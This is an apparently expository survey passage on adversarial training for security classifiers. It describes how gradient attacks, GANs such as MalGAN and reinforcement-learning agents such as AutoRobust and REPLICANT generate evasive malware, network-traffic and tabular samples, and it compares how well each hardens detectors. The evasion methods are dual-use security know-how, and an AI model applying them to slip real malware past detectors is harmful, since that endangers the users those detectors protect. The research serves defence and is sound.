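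Training with rFGSM also raised the network's false-positive rate from 8.2% to 11.8%. Accuracy fell by just 0.6 percentage points, because the network missed fewer malicious programs and half the test set was malicious. In ordinary use, where a much larger share of files is harmless, the extra false alarms would lower accuracy much more. Training with BGA left the false-positive rate unchanged.

How often the generator runs seems to matter as much as the choice of generator. In the 2016 version of their study, *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification*, Grosse and colleagues generated samples once and trained for one more pass, which achieved very little. Using 100 samples lowered the attack success rate against one network from 73% to 67%, but using 250 raised it to 79%. Al-Dujaili and colleagues ran the same kind of generator for every batch and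 cut its evasion rate from 99.7% to 15.6%. The comparison is loose because the data and networks differed.

All these generators only add features. Li and colleagues adapted PGD to discrete malware features so that it can also remove them, which suits a defender who expects attackers to rewrite their code.

### Repairing records as the search goes

In tabular data, any gradient step can break the rules that connect the features. An early remedy, CPGD (constrained projected gradient descent), subtracts the penalty for each broken rule from the loss:

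$$L'(x) = L(\theta, x, y) - \sum_i \text{penalty}_i(x)$$

A step that fools the classifier by breaking a rule then gains less. Still, CPGD often finds no point that both fools the classifier and obeys the rules. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* attributes this to a step size that shrinks on a fixed schedule, a single starting point and no check on the rules between steps. The paper's replacement for CPGD, called CAPGD, changes all three.

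CAPGD starts with large steps and halves them when progress stalls, for example when fewer than three quarters of recent steps have increased the loss. It runs once from the original record and once from a random point nearby, in case the original is surrounded by invalid records. It also carries over part of the previous move, which smooths the path. After each step, a repair operation recalculates any feature that is defined by a formula. If a step changes the term of a loan, for example, the repair recomputes the instalment. The repair works only for rules that set a feature equal to an expression. A rule such as "open accounts cannot exceed total accounts" still depends on the penalty.

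Across four datasets and five types of neural network, CAPGD found valid adversarial samples for 6,597 records on which CPGD and another older gradient attack both failed. CPGD succeeded on 132 records, and CAPGD succeeded on all of those too. On the heavily constrained botnet data, CAPGD found no valid samples.

The full attack, CAA, therefore runs CAPGD first and passes any records that still don't fool the classifier to MOEVA, an evolutionary search. MOEVA keeps a population of altered copies of a record and scores each on how well it fools the classifier, stays close to the original and obeys the rules. It combines and randomly mutates the best copies to make the next generation. On the botnet data, CAA lowered one network's accuracy from 96.1% to 0%.

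CAA saves time by running CAPGD, the faster gradient attack, before MOEVA, the slower search. CAPGD took 1 to 9 seconds per run, MOEVA took 48 to 165, and CAA took 10 to 182. CAA was up to five times faster than MOEVA alone, but slightly slower on the botnet data, where the gradient stage added time without helping. CAPGD and MOEVA each also found adversarial samples for records where the other failed.

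A classifier can look robust only because the search stopped early. Two of the botnet-detection networks kept 94.0% and 40.8% accuracy against CAA at its usual setting. With ten times as many search iterations, accuracy fell to zero for both, though two other networks still resisted the attack.

### TabularBench

*Tabular Bench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) uses CAA to compare defences for tabular classifiers. Its benchmark, TabularBench, covers botnet traffic, loans, Windows malware, phishing links and survival in intensive care. The datasets have between 11,430 and 1.2 million records, and between 28 and 24,222 features. The benchmark includes five network designs, two of them based on transformers. Counting every combination of training method and added data, it holds more than 200 models.

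The table shows accuracy under CAA, as a percentage, before and after adversarial training without added data.

| Network | Botnet | Loans | Malware | Phishing | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 95.3 → 95.3 | 7.9 → 70.3 | 94.0 → 95.0 | 8.9 → 56.7 | 45.9 → 65.1 |
| RLN | 94.1 → 97.1 | 0.0 → 63.0 | 94.0 → 96.0 | 10.8 → 56.2 | 60.9 → 66.6 |
| VIME | 40.8 → 94.0 | 2.4 → 10.4 | 95.0 → 92.0 | 49.5 → 69.8 | 50.3 → 52.1 |
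| STG | 95.3 → 95.1 | 53.6 → 12.1 | 93.0 → 93.0 | 58.0 → 90.0 | 50.3 → 45.2 |
| TabNet | 0.0 → 0.2 | 0.4 → 0.0 | 97.0 → 99.0 | 11.0 → 91.8 | 5.3 → 58.4 |

The gains on phishing and on some of the loan models are large. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* reports nearly identical figures for four of these datasets and states that the training samples came from plain PGD, which ignores the rules. So training on samples that break the rules can still protect a model against an attack that obeys them, as it did for botnet traffic in the hardening study by Dyrmishi and colleagues.

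Simonetto and colleagues write in *Constrained Adaptive Attack* that adversarial training improved robustness in every case, but in their own figures robustness fell in five of the 25 combinations. Adversarial training also cut TabNet's clean accuracy from 67.4% to 0.0% on loans and from 96.0% to 0.2% on botnet traffic. The paper's accuracies cover only the class that an attacker wants to escape, such as phishing links. A classifier that flags almost everything could therefore score high, so a defender also needs the false-positive rate.

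The malware networks resisted CAA without any hardening. This may be more because 24,222 features are hard to search than because the networks are strong. In the hardening study, which supplied this dataset, edits to real programs evaded an unhardened random forest about a quarter of the time.

TabularBench also tests whether more data helps. Simonetto and colleagues trained five generative models to imitate each dataset, then generated 100 synthetic records for every real one. Unlike adversarial samples, these records are meant to look ordinary. A sixth method, Cutmix, combines half the features of one record with half from another in the same class. Each training batch contained equal numbers of real and synthetic records, and adversarial training altered half of each.

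Adversarial training with some form of synthetic data gave more robustness than adversarial training alone in 16 of the 20 combinations of dataset and network, excluding the malware data. No method was consistently best, but Cutmix, the simplest, was best most often, in seven combinations. On phishing links, synthetic data from two of the generative models, used without adversarial training, gave more robustness than adversarial training alone. Some synthetic data lowered robustness while clean accuracy stayed about the same, so a defender has to test each method under attack.

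### Solving for valid network traffic

Classifiers of network traffic often read summary statistics, such as the average gap between packets. PGD changes each statistic separately, so it may produce a minimum gap longer than the maximum. PANTS, a tool that Jin and Apostolaki (2024) describe in *Robustifying ML-powered Network Classifiers with PANTS*, uses a gradient method to choose target statistics and an SMT solver to find packets that produce them. An SMT solver either finds values that meet a set of logical and arithmetic conditions or establishes that none exist.

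PANTS first computes an adversarial feature vector, then ranks the features by how far the gradient method moved them. It gives the solver the most-changed feature as a target, along with the limits on the attacker and the rules of the network, which it never drops. If a solution exists, PANTS keeps that target and adds the next. If not, it drops the target and tries the next. It then recomputes the features from the packets the solver found and checks whether they fool the classifier.

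Suppose a flow has three packets, with gaps of 10, 20 and 30 milliseconds before them. The attacker controls the first and third and may add at most 20% to the total time, or 12 milliseconds. If the targets are a maximum gap of 38 milliseconds and an average gap of 23, the solver can delay the third packet by 8 milliseconds and the first by 1. An average of 25 would need 15 milliseconds of delay, which exceeds the limit, so PANTS would drop that target and keep the maximum.

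The solver can run out of time on long flows. PANTS then splits the flow into pieces and solves them separately, which treats some statistics only approximately. The final check catches any sample that no longer fools the classifier. PANTS produces about 1.7 samples a second on average, and about 0.3 for the slowest combination of classifier and attacker.

Jin and Apostolaki tested PANTS on three tasks: detecting VPN connections, identifying mobile apps and estimating video quality. In the median case, PANTS found adversarial versions of 35.3% of flows, compared with 19.6% for Amoeba, a trained generator, and 10.3% for BAP, which perturbs each packet separately.

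To harden a classifier, they generated samples against the trained model, added them to the training data, continued training and repeated the cycle. They also kept valid samples that had failed to fool the classifier, because these lie close to its decision boundary. Robustness improved by an average of 52.7% across attacks by all three generators, compared with 21.8% when the training samples came from Amoeba. Hardening also helped against attackers with twice the allowance and the added ability to split packets, though none of the hardened classifiers became immune to attack.

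The lowest accuracy among the classifiers fell from 76.7% to 74.0% for app identification and from 89.0% to 86.0% for VPN detection, while the highest barely changed. Jin and Apostolaki are therefore nearly right to describe accuracy as unharmed.

Two comparisons on app identification help explain the gain. Retraining in rounds on PGD's samples, which need not correspond to any real traffic, gave no protection. Running PGD throughout training protected the classifiers but reduced their accuracy. Jin and Apostolaki also tried adding the same amount of synthetic traffic from NetShare, a generative model that imitates real flows, but this hardly changed robustness. This result is less encouraging for synthetic data than TabularBench's, though TabularBench mostly combined synthetic data with adversarial training.

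### When the classifier has no usable gradient

A random forest has no gradient to follow, and a bought-in product may reveal only its outputs. One option is to estimate the gradient from queries. The generator raises a feature slightly, lowers it slightly and compares the losses:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{L(x + h e_i) - L(x - h e_i)}{2h}$$

Here $e_i$ changes only feature $i$, and $h$ is the size of the change. One full estimate for TabularBench's 756 botnet features would take 1,512 queries. ZOO (zeroth-order optimisation), which PANTS can use in place of PGD, saves queries by working on a few features at a time and favouring the important ones. A forest's score changes in jumps, so the estimate will be zero unless $h$ is large enough to cross one.

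Evolutionary search doesn't use gradients. MOEVA, for example, needs only the classifier's scores and works on forests as well as networks. The choice of search matters a lot. In the *Constrained Adaptive Attack* tests, an older query-based search, BF*, took between 12 and 10,472 seconds per run and beat CAA in only one case out of 20, by 0.6 percentage points. According to Simonetto and colleagues, much of the research on query-based attacks has aimed at using fewer queries. That matters most to outsiders, since defenders can query their own classifier as often as their computing resources allow.

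The remaining option is to train a *surrogate*, a differentiable model for the same task, attack it with gradients and try the resulting samples on the real classifier. When Jin and Apostolaki did this between four kinds of app classifier, including a random forest, more than half of the samples carried over in most pairings. Samples that do not carry over can mislead a defender about how much the training has covered, which may partly explain why PGD samples did so little for the random forest in the hardening study. Checking every candidate against the real classifier takes one query per candidate and shows how many are adversarial for that classifier.

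The table compares the methods. Speeds come from different machines and tasks, so they show only rough orders of magnitude.

| Method | What it needs | Speed | Realisable output? | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | Gradients, continuous features | Thousandths to tenths of a second per sample | Often not | Low, unless it starts from random points |
| dFGSM, rFGSM | Gradients, a list of features that can be added | 50 gradient steps per sample in the tests | Only if each feature can be added on its own | 2.6 and 4.0 times ordinary training |
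| BGA, BCA | As for dFGSM | Up to 50 gradient steps per sample in the tests | As for dFGSM | 3.5 and 1.0 times |
| Grosse and colleagues' attack | Gradients, a list of safe additions | One gradient per added feature | Yes for manifest entries, barring automatic clean-up | 1.6 times |
| CAPGD | Gradients, written constraints | 1 to 9 seconds per run | Obeys the written constraints, which may be incomplete | Not measured |
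| MOEVA | Scores, written constraints | 48 to 165 seconds per run | As for CAPGD | Not measured; solves some records CAPGD misses |
| CAA | Gradients, scores, written constraints | 10 to 182 seconds per run | As for CAPGD | Covers more records than either part alone |
| PANTS | Gradients or scores, rules for packets and features | About 1.7 samples per second | Yes, within the rules supplied | About 1 to 180 samples per original flow |
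| ZOO | Scores | Two queries per feature estimated | Often not, unless combined with a solver | Not measured |
| Surrogate | Training data, a second model | Training time plus the chosen attack | Depends on the attack | Depends on the attack |

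## Training a model to generate adversarial samples

Unlike a search, a trained generator learns in advance, from many inputs, which changes fool the classifier. It can then alter a new input in a single pass or a short series of steps. The generator GAPGAN needs less than 20 milliseconds per malware sample once trained, according to *A Comparison of Adversarial Learning Techniques for Malware Detection* (2023). The AIMED search took 45 seconds per program, though that included running the program.

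Defenders benefit less from this speed than attackers do, because they may have to retrain the generator each time they train the classifier on its samples. A generator trained to fool the old classifier may fail against the updated one.

### MalGAN

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two neural networks that train against each other. In the original design, a generator turns random numbers into artificial data, such as pictures, and a discriminator learns to tell the artificial data from real examples. As each network improves, the other's task gets harder.

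Hu and Tan (2017), in *Generating Adversarial Malware Examples for Black-Box Attacks Based on GAN*, adapted this design to malware and called the result MalGAN. They described each program by 160 binary features, each recording whether the program calls a particular system function. The generator takes a malicious program's features $m$ together with ten random numbers $z$, and outputs a number between 0 and 1 for every feature. Outputs above 0.5 become additions to the program:

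$$m' = m \lor \mathbf{1}\{o > 0.5\}$$

Here $o$ is the generator's output, and the "or" is the same add-only mask as in dFGSM. If a program has features (1, 0, 0, 1) and the output is (0.2, 0.9, 0.3, 0.1), the altered version is (1, 1, 0, 1). The random numbers let the generator produce several versions of the same program.

No gradient passes through the rounding, so Hu and Tan replaced it during training with a smooth version, $G(m, z) = \max(m, o)$. In the example, this gives (1, 0.9, 0.3, 1). The gradient then reaches the generator only through the second and third features, the ones an attacker could still add.

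The detector under attack poses a second problem. It is a black box that returns only labels, so it supplies no gradient at all. MalGAN therefore trains a substitute detector $D$ to imitate it. At each step, the generator alters a batch of malware, the black-box detector labels the altered programs and a batch of benign ones, and the substitute learns from those labels by minimising

$$L_D = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x \in B}\log\big(1 - D(x)\big) - \mathbb{E}_{x \in M}\log D(x)$$

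$D(x)$ is the substitute's estimate of the probability that $x$ is malicious. $B$ contains the programs that the black-box detector labelled benign, and $M$ those it labelled malicious. A malicious program that slips past the detector belongs in $B$, because the substitute has to copy the detector's mistakes as well as its correct answers. The generator then minimises

$$L_G = \mathbb{E}_{m,\,z}\log D\big(G(m, z)\big)$$

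over real malware $m$, which lowers the substitute's estimate that the altered programs are malicious. $L_G$ contains no term for the number of added features, so the generator can make very large changes at no cost.

Hu and Tan tested MalGAN on 180,000 programs, about 30% of them malicious, against six kinds of detector. The detectors caught more than 91% of the unaltered malware in the test set. After MalGAN altered the malware, they caught at most 0.2% of it when MalGAN and the detector were trained on the same data, and at most 2.1% when the training data differed.

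For comparison, the MalGAN paper trains a substitute for a random forest on ordinary programs and attacks it with the method of Grosse and colleagues, which changes one feature at a time. The forest still caught 91.0% of the resulting test samples. The substitute copied the forest on ordinary programs, but the search soon produced combinations of features unlike any in those programs, and the two models disagreed on them. MalGAN avoids this by updating its substitute on the generator's latest samples throughout training. A defender who uses a substitute for a classifier without gradients faces the same problem and can use the same remedy.

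### Why retraining once was not enough

Hu and Tan then retrained the random forest on MalGAN's samples, and it detected 100% of them, including those made from malware in the test set. After they retrained the generator against the new forest for only one pass through its training data, the detection rate fell to 0%. They repeated both steps ten times with the same result.

The retrained forest had learned to recognise the samples that one version of the generator produced. In terms of the min-max objective, the outer step had fitted the classifier to a fixed set of samples, but the inner step, which searches for worse ones, was not repeated. The 100% was measured on samples from the same generator that supplied the training data, and a defender who stopped there would have released a detector with almost no resistance to an attacker who retrained the generator.

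Hu and Tan conclude that detectors based on machine learning can hardly work under these conditions. Their experiment does not support so broad a conclusion, because the perturbations they allow may make some malicious and harmless programs impossible to tell apart. Suppose a malicious program calls 20 of the 160 functions, and a harmless program calls the same 20 and 30 others. The generator is allowed to add those 30 to the malicious program, which makes the two feature vectors identical, so no detector that uses only these features can label both correctly. More informative features or a limit on additions would make detection easier.

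Hu and Tan do not specify whether the forest's training set in each round included samples from earlier rounds. If it didn't, the ten rounds may also have been less effective than they could have been, because the generator could have returned to combinations the forest no longer detected. The spammer in the game of Dalvi and colleagues similarly returned to words after they had stopped looking suspicious. Hu and Tan also do not report false positives after retraining, so it is unknown whether the temporary 100% detection rate came with more of them.

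### Later GANs and a less consistent repeat

MalGAN had many successors. One trained the generator and the detector on different lists of system functions, which removed the assumption that an attacker knows exactly which features the detector uses. Others changed the loss to deal with *mode collapse*, in which a generator produces nearly the same output whatever random numbers it receives. *Generative Adversarial Networks for Malware Detection* (Dunmore et al., 2023) describes several that use a least-squares loss for this purpose. Mode collapse is a bigger problem for defenders than for attackers, because an attacker needs only one sample that works, while a defender needs samples from as much of the perturbation set as possible.

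GAN training is also erratic. Hu and Tan's detection rate fluctuated before falling to about zero by the fortieth pass through the data, and they kept the version of the generator that did best on separate validation data. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification* (2019), which rebuilt MalGAN's architecture, suggests more stable methods such as Wasserstein GANs, which replace the original loss with a measure of distance between the real and generated data.

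*Mal-D2GAN* (Hoang, Pham and Bui, 2025) combined a least-squares loss with a second detector. The first detector imitates the black box, as in MalGAN. The second learns to separate real benign programs from the generator's output, as the discriminator does in an ordinary GAN. The generator has to lower both detectors' scores, so its samples should resemble benign programs as well as evade the black box.

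They repeated the retraining test with five kinds of detector and three GANs, using 20,000 programs. In every case, the retrained detector caught all the adversarial samples at first. The table shows the percentage it caught after they retrained the GAN.

| Detector | Mal-D2GAN | Mal-LSGAN | MalGAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.3 | 100 | 17.0 |
| Decision tree | 0.9 | 20.1 | 36.9 |
| AdaBoost | 0.0 | 14.4 | 20.7 |
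| Gradient boosting | 0.0 | 100 | 43.6 |
| Nearest neighbours | 14.7 | 11.1 | 87.3 |

Mal-D2GAN recovered almost fully against four detectors and largely against the fifth. Of the older GANs, Mal-LSGAN, a least-squares design, failed completely against two detectors, and MalGAN recovered only partly.

These failures are weak evidence that retraining had made the detectors robust. Hoang and colleagues trained each GAN for 20 passes and retrained it for 5, while Hu and Tan allowed up to 100 and saw MalGAN settle at around 40. The MalGAN in the 2025 comparison was also weak before any retraining. The random forest caught 31.8% of its test samples and the nearest-neighbours detector caught 61.3%, whereas the random forest in the original study caught less than 1%. MalGAN did better against the random forest after the detector's retraining than before. A defender who sees a generator fail should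 therefore train it for longer, and try another, before concluding that the classifier is robust.

Mal-D2GAN's results, from different data and four more kinds of detector, support Hu and Tan's main point. Hoang and colleagues also cite AAGAN, an Android system whose generator still evaded the detector 89% of the time after five rounds of retraining.

### Adversarial GANs and GANs that balance classes

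Researchers in *intrusion detection*, the classification of network traffic as normal or hostile, use GANs for two purposes that are easy to confuse. One is to supply more examples of rare attacks. Training data often contain very few of these, so many researchers generate more with a GAN to give the classifier enough examples of each class to learn it. *GMA-SAWGAN-GP* (2026), for example, is a GAN that generates extra training data to improve detection on ordinary traffic.

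The losses show the difference. A GAN for balancing classes uses some version of the original objective:

$$\min_G \max_D\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\log D(x) + \mathbb{E}_{z}\log\big(1 - D(G(z))\big)$$

In this formula, $D$ estimates the probability that a record is real, and the generator succeeds when its records resemble real ones. The formula doesn't include the intrusion detector. The detector may already label a typical example of a rare attack correctly, in which case the example is of little use for learning to resist evasion. In an adversarial GAN, the generator's loss depends on the detector or an imitation of it, and the generator succeeds when the detector mislabels a record.

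Ndayipfukamiye, Ding and colleagues (2025) counted the papers that used GANs for each purpose in their review, *Adversarial Defense in Cybersecurity*, which now covers papers from January 2021 to June 2026. Of 289 papers on GANs in security, 44 were mainly about adding or balancing data, 21 were mainly about hardening a model against adversarial samples, and 200 used GANs to detect threats directly. The counts may be skewed because the reviewers could not obtain 410 of the 718 papers they wanted to read in full.

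They argue that using generated samples to balance a dataset requires different evidence from using them to harden a classifier. To show that the samples help with balancing, a study should keep the classifier unchanged, compare them with simpler ways to balance the data, and test on real records. To show that they harden the classifier, it should specify the attacker, including its knowledge and limits, report results on clean data, and preferably test against an attack not used in training. A higher detection rate on ordinary traffic therefore doesn't show that a classifier is harder to evade. In Jin and Apostolaki's experiment, for example, adding imitation traffic from NetShare hardly changed robustness.

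The evidence for both uses is limited. Among the 231 papers with original experiments, 13.4% removed parts of the system to see which mattered, and 6.9% repeated their runs. None of the 289 papers showed sustained use in a working system.

GANs that generate adversarial traffic date back at least to *IDSGAN* (Lin, Shi and Xue, 2018). Its generator modifies records of malicious traffic to evade a black-box detector. To keep the attack valid, it changes only "nonfunctional" features, those the attack does not depend on. In a flooding attack, for instance, the volume of traffic does the damage, so a generator that lowered it would produce a harmless record labeled as malicious.

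*SIGMA* (2019) used the same idea for defence, generating attacks with a GAN to strengthen an intrusion detector. It creates features from random numbers, then copies in the functional features of a real attack. Its researchers identified these features for each type of attack by statistically analysing the data. Copying them preserves part of the attack but does not ensure that the remaining features agree with them or with one another, so a record can still break an arithmetic rule such as the one linking total bytes to connections.

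### Training on one generator and testing on another

In *Enhancing Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Soltani, Nejadshamsi and colleagues (2026) train a classifier on samples from either a GAN or a gradient method, then test it on samples from the other. This is a better test than the one on which Hu and Tan's random forest scored 100%, because the classifier cannot pass by recognising patterns specific to one generator.

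Their GAN changes only the features an attacker could alter. They apply the same restriction to their gradient method, FGSM, the single-step method of Goodfellow and colleagues. The defence has two layers. In the first, seven classifiers label each record and an eighth combines their answers. If the result is "benign", the second layer checks the record with an autoencoder, a network that has learned to compress and reconstruct normal traffic. A record that it reconstructs badly is probably abnormal.

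With both layers in place, adversarial training raised the detection rate from 77.8% to 93.0% on the NSL-KDD dataset and from 86.2% to nearly 100% on UNSW-NB15. Adding the autoencoder to the hardened classifiers contributed less, 2.7 percentage points on NSL-KDD and 0.2 on UNSW-NB15.

These detection rates may have come with many false alarms. The system was only 77.7% accurate on unmodified UNSW-NB15 traffic. If that figure and the near-perfect detection rate describe the same model, nearly all of its errors were false alarms. On the same data, a nearest-neighbours classifier without adversarial training had a higher F1 score than the hardened system on unmodified traffic, GAN samples and FGSM samples.

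The FGSM samples were also a weak test. On NSL-KDD, several undefended classifiers scored higher on them than on unmodified traffic, with nearest neighbours rising from 77.1 to 83.6. The published tables do not show which generator supplied the training samples for each result, so it is unclear how much protection carried over from one generator to the other. NSL-KDD dates from 2009, and a classifier's resistance on it may be a poor guide to its resistance on present-day traffic. The design of the test is worth copying, but the results don't establish whether training on GAN samples protects against other attacks.

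### Learning a sequence of edits

A GAN produces a whole feature vector at once, and someone still has to find a working program or packet sequence to match it. Reinforcement learning avoids this by training a model, called an *agent*, to choose edits one at a time. At each step, the agent observes a *state*, which describes the object as it now stands. It picks an *action*, which is one edit from a list, and receives a *reward*, a number that is high when the edit helps to evade the classifier. Its *policy* $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Training adjusts the policy to increase the expected total reward:

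$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. An attempt ends when the object evades the classifier or the agent reaches its step limit.

The agent chooses only from edits that preserve the program's function, so a program that worked originally still works however many edits are made. Unlike a gradient method, the agent therefore never leaves the set of reachable programs. This holds only if the edits also work in combination, so the system has to rule out combinations that would break the program, such as two inserted pieces of code that clash.

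The reward is just a number, so the classifier doesn't need to provide a gradient. It can be a random forest or a commercial product, as long as it returns a score or at least a label. If it returns only labels, the agent learns nothing until some combination of edits evades the classifier, which makes training slower.

An early system, Gym-malware, trained an agent to edit Windows programs with changes such as adding unused entries or extra bytes. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) describes a test on 200 programs kept out of training, in which the agent evaded the classifier 10% to 24% of the time, depending on the data. This was only about 2 percentage points better than choosing edits at random. Against commercial scanners, the agent did worse than random edits. On one collection, it reduced the median number of scanners that flagged a program from 54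 out of 65 to 26, while random edits reduced it to 16.

Most of the success came from the list of edits, and the agent had learned little. A defender who trains an agent should therefore also run random edits from the same list. If the two succeed equally often, the agent adds computation to the training loop and may narrow the range of samples.

### AutoRobust

Tsingenopoulos and colleagues used a method called AutoRobust to get their antivirus results. They trained their neural network on behaviour reports from 26,200 Windows programs, of which 8,600 were harmless and the rest came from three malware families.

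The agent's state is a list of 32 numbers that the network computes from the report just before its final decision. Each action combines three choices. The first is whether to add an entry, replace one, or replace the entry that matters most to the classifier's decision, which a separate explanation tool identifies. The second is which of the report's 13 categories to change. The third is where the new text comes from: random characters, English words, words common in harmless reports, or a mixture. The system blocks any choice that could break the program. The reward is the fall in the true class's score and the rise in the target class's score, with a small penalty for each step in some runs.

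In each of 15 rounds, a new agent attacks the current network, and its altered reports join a growing collection. The network then trains for one pass on a mixture of original and altered reports. The researchers used a new agent each time because agents from earlier rounds often failed against the retrained network, while new ones could still evade it. Hu and Tan had found the same with MalGAN, whose old samples stopped evading the detector long before it was safe.

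The final test used another newly trained agent and reports that neither the agent nor the network had seen. The table shows the agent's attack success rate with limits of 1,000 and 2,000 changes.

| Task | Training | 1,000 changes | 2,000 changes | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware or harmless | Ordinary | 73.8 | 80.2 | 99.0 |
| Malware or harmless | Gradient-based | 72.2 | 71.8 | 99.1 |
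| Malware or harmless | AutoRobust | 0.0 | 1.6 | 99.1 |
| Which malware family | Ordinary | 100 | 99.8 | 98.8 |
| Which malware family | Gradient-based | 99.5 | 99.8 | 98.8 |
| Which malware family | AutoRobust | 0.0 | 0.5 | 98.8 |

Adversarial training cut the evasion rate from about 100% to about 0% for the classifier that names malware families, and this is the result often quoted. For the malware detector, which matters more to most users, the rate started at 74% to 80% and also fell to near zero. Neither model lost accuracy on clean samples. Before adversarial training, as few as ten changes were often enough to evade the network.

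According to the explanation tool, the malware detector at first relied heavily on file names, which an attacker can change at will. Over successive rounds, it relied less on files and more on registry keys and system functions. System functions became the most important category for the malware family classifier. They are the only category in which the agent could add entries but not replace them, so their evidence is the hardest to remove. Tong and colleagues had to identify such conserved features before training, whereas this network came to rely on them through training alone.

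Repeated rounds worked for AutoRobust but failed for MalGAN, for several possible reasons. AutoRobust kept the samples from every round and limited the number of changes. Its behaviour reports also contain far more information than MalGAN's 160 yes-or-no features, so a disguised program is less likely to become identical to a harmless one. No experiment has separated these causes. AutoRobust's task was fairly narrow, with only three malware families run without network access.

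The theorem of Tsingenopoulos and colleagues refers to the best possible agent, and the ones they trained may fall well short of it.

### REPLICANT

REPLICANT, a system by McFadden and colleagues, uses reinforcement learning to modify malicious Android apps. It transplants "gadgets", self-contained pieces of code from harmless apps, into the malicious app. One part of the policy decides whether to submit the app to the detector or modify it further, and the other chooses which gadget to add. The system blocks gadgets that would conflict with earlier ones or add nothing new.

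For black-box attacks, the agent receives 100 points for evading the detector and loses one point for each gadget and each time the detector catches the app. If the app evades the detector on its second submission, after five gadgets, the agent earns 100 − 5 − 1 = 94 points. The agent trains against a surrogate and then attacks the real detector, which returns only labels.

A generator trained against one classifier can also evade others. McFadden and colleagues tested 1,764 combinations of surrogate and target classifiers, varying the detectors, features and training periods. Within twenty submissions per app, the policy trained on the surrogate evaded the target for 78.8% of apps. When they instead used the policy to fool the surrogate and then passed the finished samples to the target, 43.3% evaded it. A defender who tests a classifier on a stored collection of adversarial samples may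 therefore underestimate an attacker who can keep adapting.

In the study, a random baseline using the same gadgets succeeded 59.4% of the time. The researchers also adapted five earlier reinforcement-learning designs from Windows malware research. Two reached 73.2% and 71.2%, but the other three scored between 56.6% and 59.7%, practically no better than random. How the agent learns matters a good deal, because a poorly designed one can take a lot of training without beating the random baseline.

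### Hardening with a policy or with a greedy attack

McFadden and colleagues then compared REPLICANT with APG, a greedy attack from Pierazzi and colleagues, as a source of training samples. APG treats each app separately and adds gadgets in order of how much each lowers the detector's score. Both generators had full access to the detector and used the same gadgets. With full access, REPLICANT does not need to limit its submissions, so it submits the app to the detector after every edit, and its reward is the fall in the detector's confidence.

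The researchers hardened seven detectors over 15 rounds with each generator. In every REPLICANT round, they trained a new policy against the current detector, for longer in later rounds, and collected every successful sample it found during training. They then trained the detector again with those samples added. The test used malware from the two years after the training period. The table shows both attackers' success rates against each hardened detector.

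| Detector | REPLICANT attack, hardened on REPLICANT | REPLICANT attack, hardened on APG | APG attack, hardened on REPLICANT | APG attack, hardened on APG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM (linear) | 9.8 | 99.9 | 10.1 | 100.0 |
| SecSVM (linear) | 8.9 | 48.4 | 9.3 | 49.3 |
| Random forest | 1.9 | 77.4 | 3.7 | 7.8 |
| DeepDrebin | 7.2 | 12.1 | 17.2 | 13.6 |
| RAMDA | 16.0 | 86.9 | 14.0 | 19.6 |
| HCC | 18.2 | 25.7 | 51.2 | 46.6 |
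| DRMD | 7.6 | 86.4 | 8.8 | 12.2 |
| **Mean** | **9.9** | **62.4** | **16.3** | **35.6** |

On average, detectors hardened on REPLICANT's samples resisted both attacks, although they had not been trained on samples from the greedy attack, APG. Hardening on APG's samples worked less well, even against APG. It protected the random forest, RAMDA and DRMD well against APG but very little against REPLICANT, so a defender who tested only with APG would have considered these three detectors safe.

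The linear SVM is the clearest example of the MalGAN problem. After fifteen rounds of training on greedy samples, every greedy attack still succeeded against it, but training on the policy's samples cut the success rate to about 10%. So robust weights existed for this model, but training on the greedy samples did not find them.

Hardening on REPLICANT left one substantial weakness that the average obscures. APG still succeeded against HCC 51.2% of the time, slightly more than after hardening on APG's own samples. The difference for DeepDrebin was in the same direction but smaller. Both classifiers are neural networks, for which the greedy samples were already fairly effective.

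McFadden and colleagues attribute the overall advantage to the variety of the samples. The greedy attack is deterministic, so each round concentrates on the few gadgets that currently lower the score most. A policy in training tries many sequences at random, including some that a finished policy would no longer use, so it produces many different versions of the same app. The detector therefore has to learn to resist a wider range of changes. Al-Dujaili and colleagues drew a similar conclusion from their results with rFGSM.

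Variety plausibly explains the gain, but the comparison doesn't isolate its effect. Policy training also produces many samples, about 16,000 distinct ones in the first round of one experiment, and this quantity may account for some of the gain. Training on equal numbers of samples from each generator would help to separate the two effects. Variety within one set of gadgets also doesn't protect against attacks that use other gadgets. When McFadden and colleagues held back half of the gadgets during hardening and then gave them to the attacker, REPLICANT's success rate rose from 8.7% to 91.3%.

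Clean performance also fell. In the first month after training, the mean F1 score was 80.4 for the original detectors, 74.8 after hardening on REPLICANT and 77.3 after hardening on APG. With REPLICANT's samples, SecSVM dropped from 78.7 to 60.8, DRMD from 76.8 to 65.9 and the linear SVM from 81.7 to 73.7. None of the other four detectors lost as much as two points, and DeepDrebin gained slightly. For the random forest, REPLICANT's samples cut the success rate of both attacks to below 4% and lowered the F1 score only from 83.3 to 81.8. The loss in clean performance therefore depended at least as much on the detector as on the generator.

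## Generating adversarial text for text classifiers

A defender can run an edited program to check that it still works, but has no equivalent test for an edited sentence, because the sentence's label depends on how a reader understands it. A text generator also can't make very small changes, because it must change at least a whole character or word. Some methods instead perturb the numbers that represent each word inside a network, but the altered numbers don't correspond to any actual text.

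How much a change in meaning matters depends on the classification task. Meng and Wattenhofer (2020), in *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, turned "Ready to bet on alternative energy?" into "Prepare to depend on alternative energy?" This changed the meaning but kept the topic, and the classifier's probability for the correct topic fell from 99.7% to 0.5%. In a film review, a similar change in meaning might reverse the verdict.

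### Replacing words one at a time

Most adversarial text generators search for words to replace. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *TextAttack*, divide this search into four parts: a goal (such as causing any wrong label), a transformation that proposes changes, constraints that reject unacceptable changes, and a method for choosing among the rest. Their software library rebuilds 16 published attacks from these parts.

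A typical search first ranks the words by influence. It swaps each word $w_j$ for a placeholder meaning "unknown word" and measures how far the probability of the true label $y$ falls:

$$S_j = P(y \mid X) - P(y \mid X \text{ with } w_j \text{ unknown})$$

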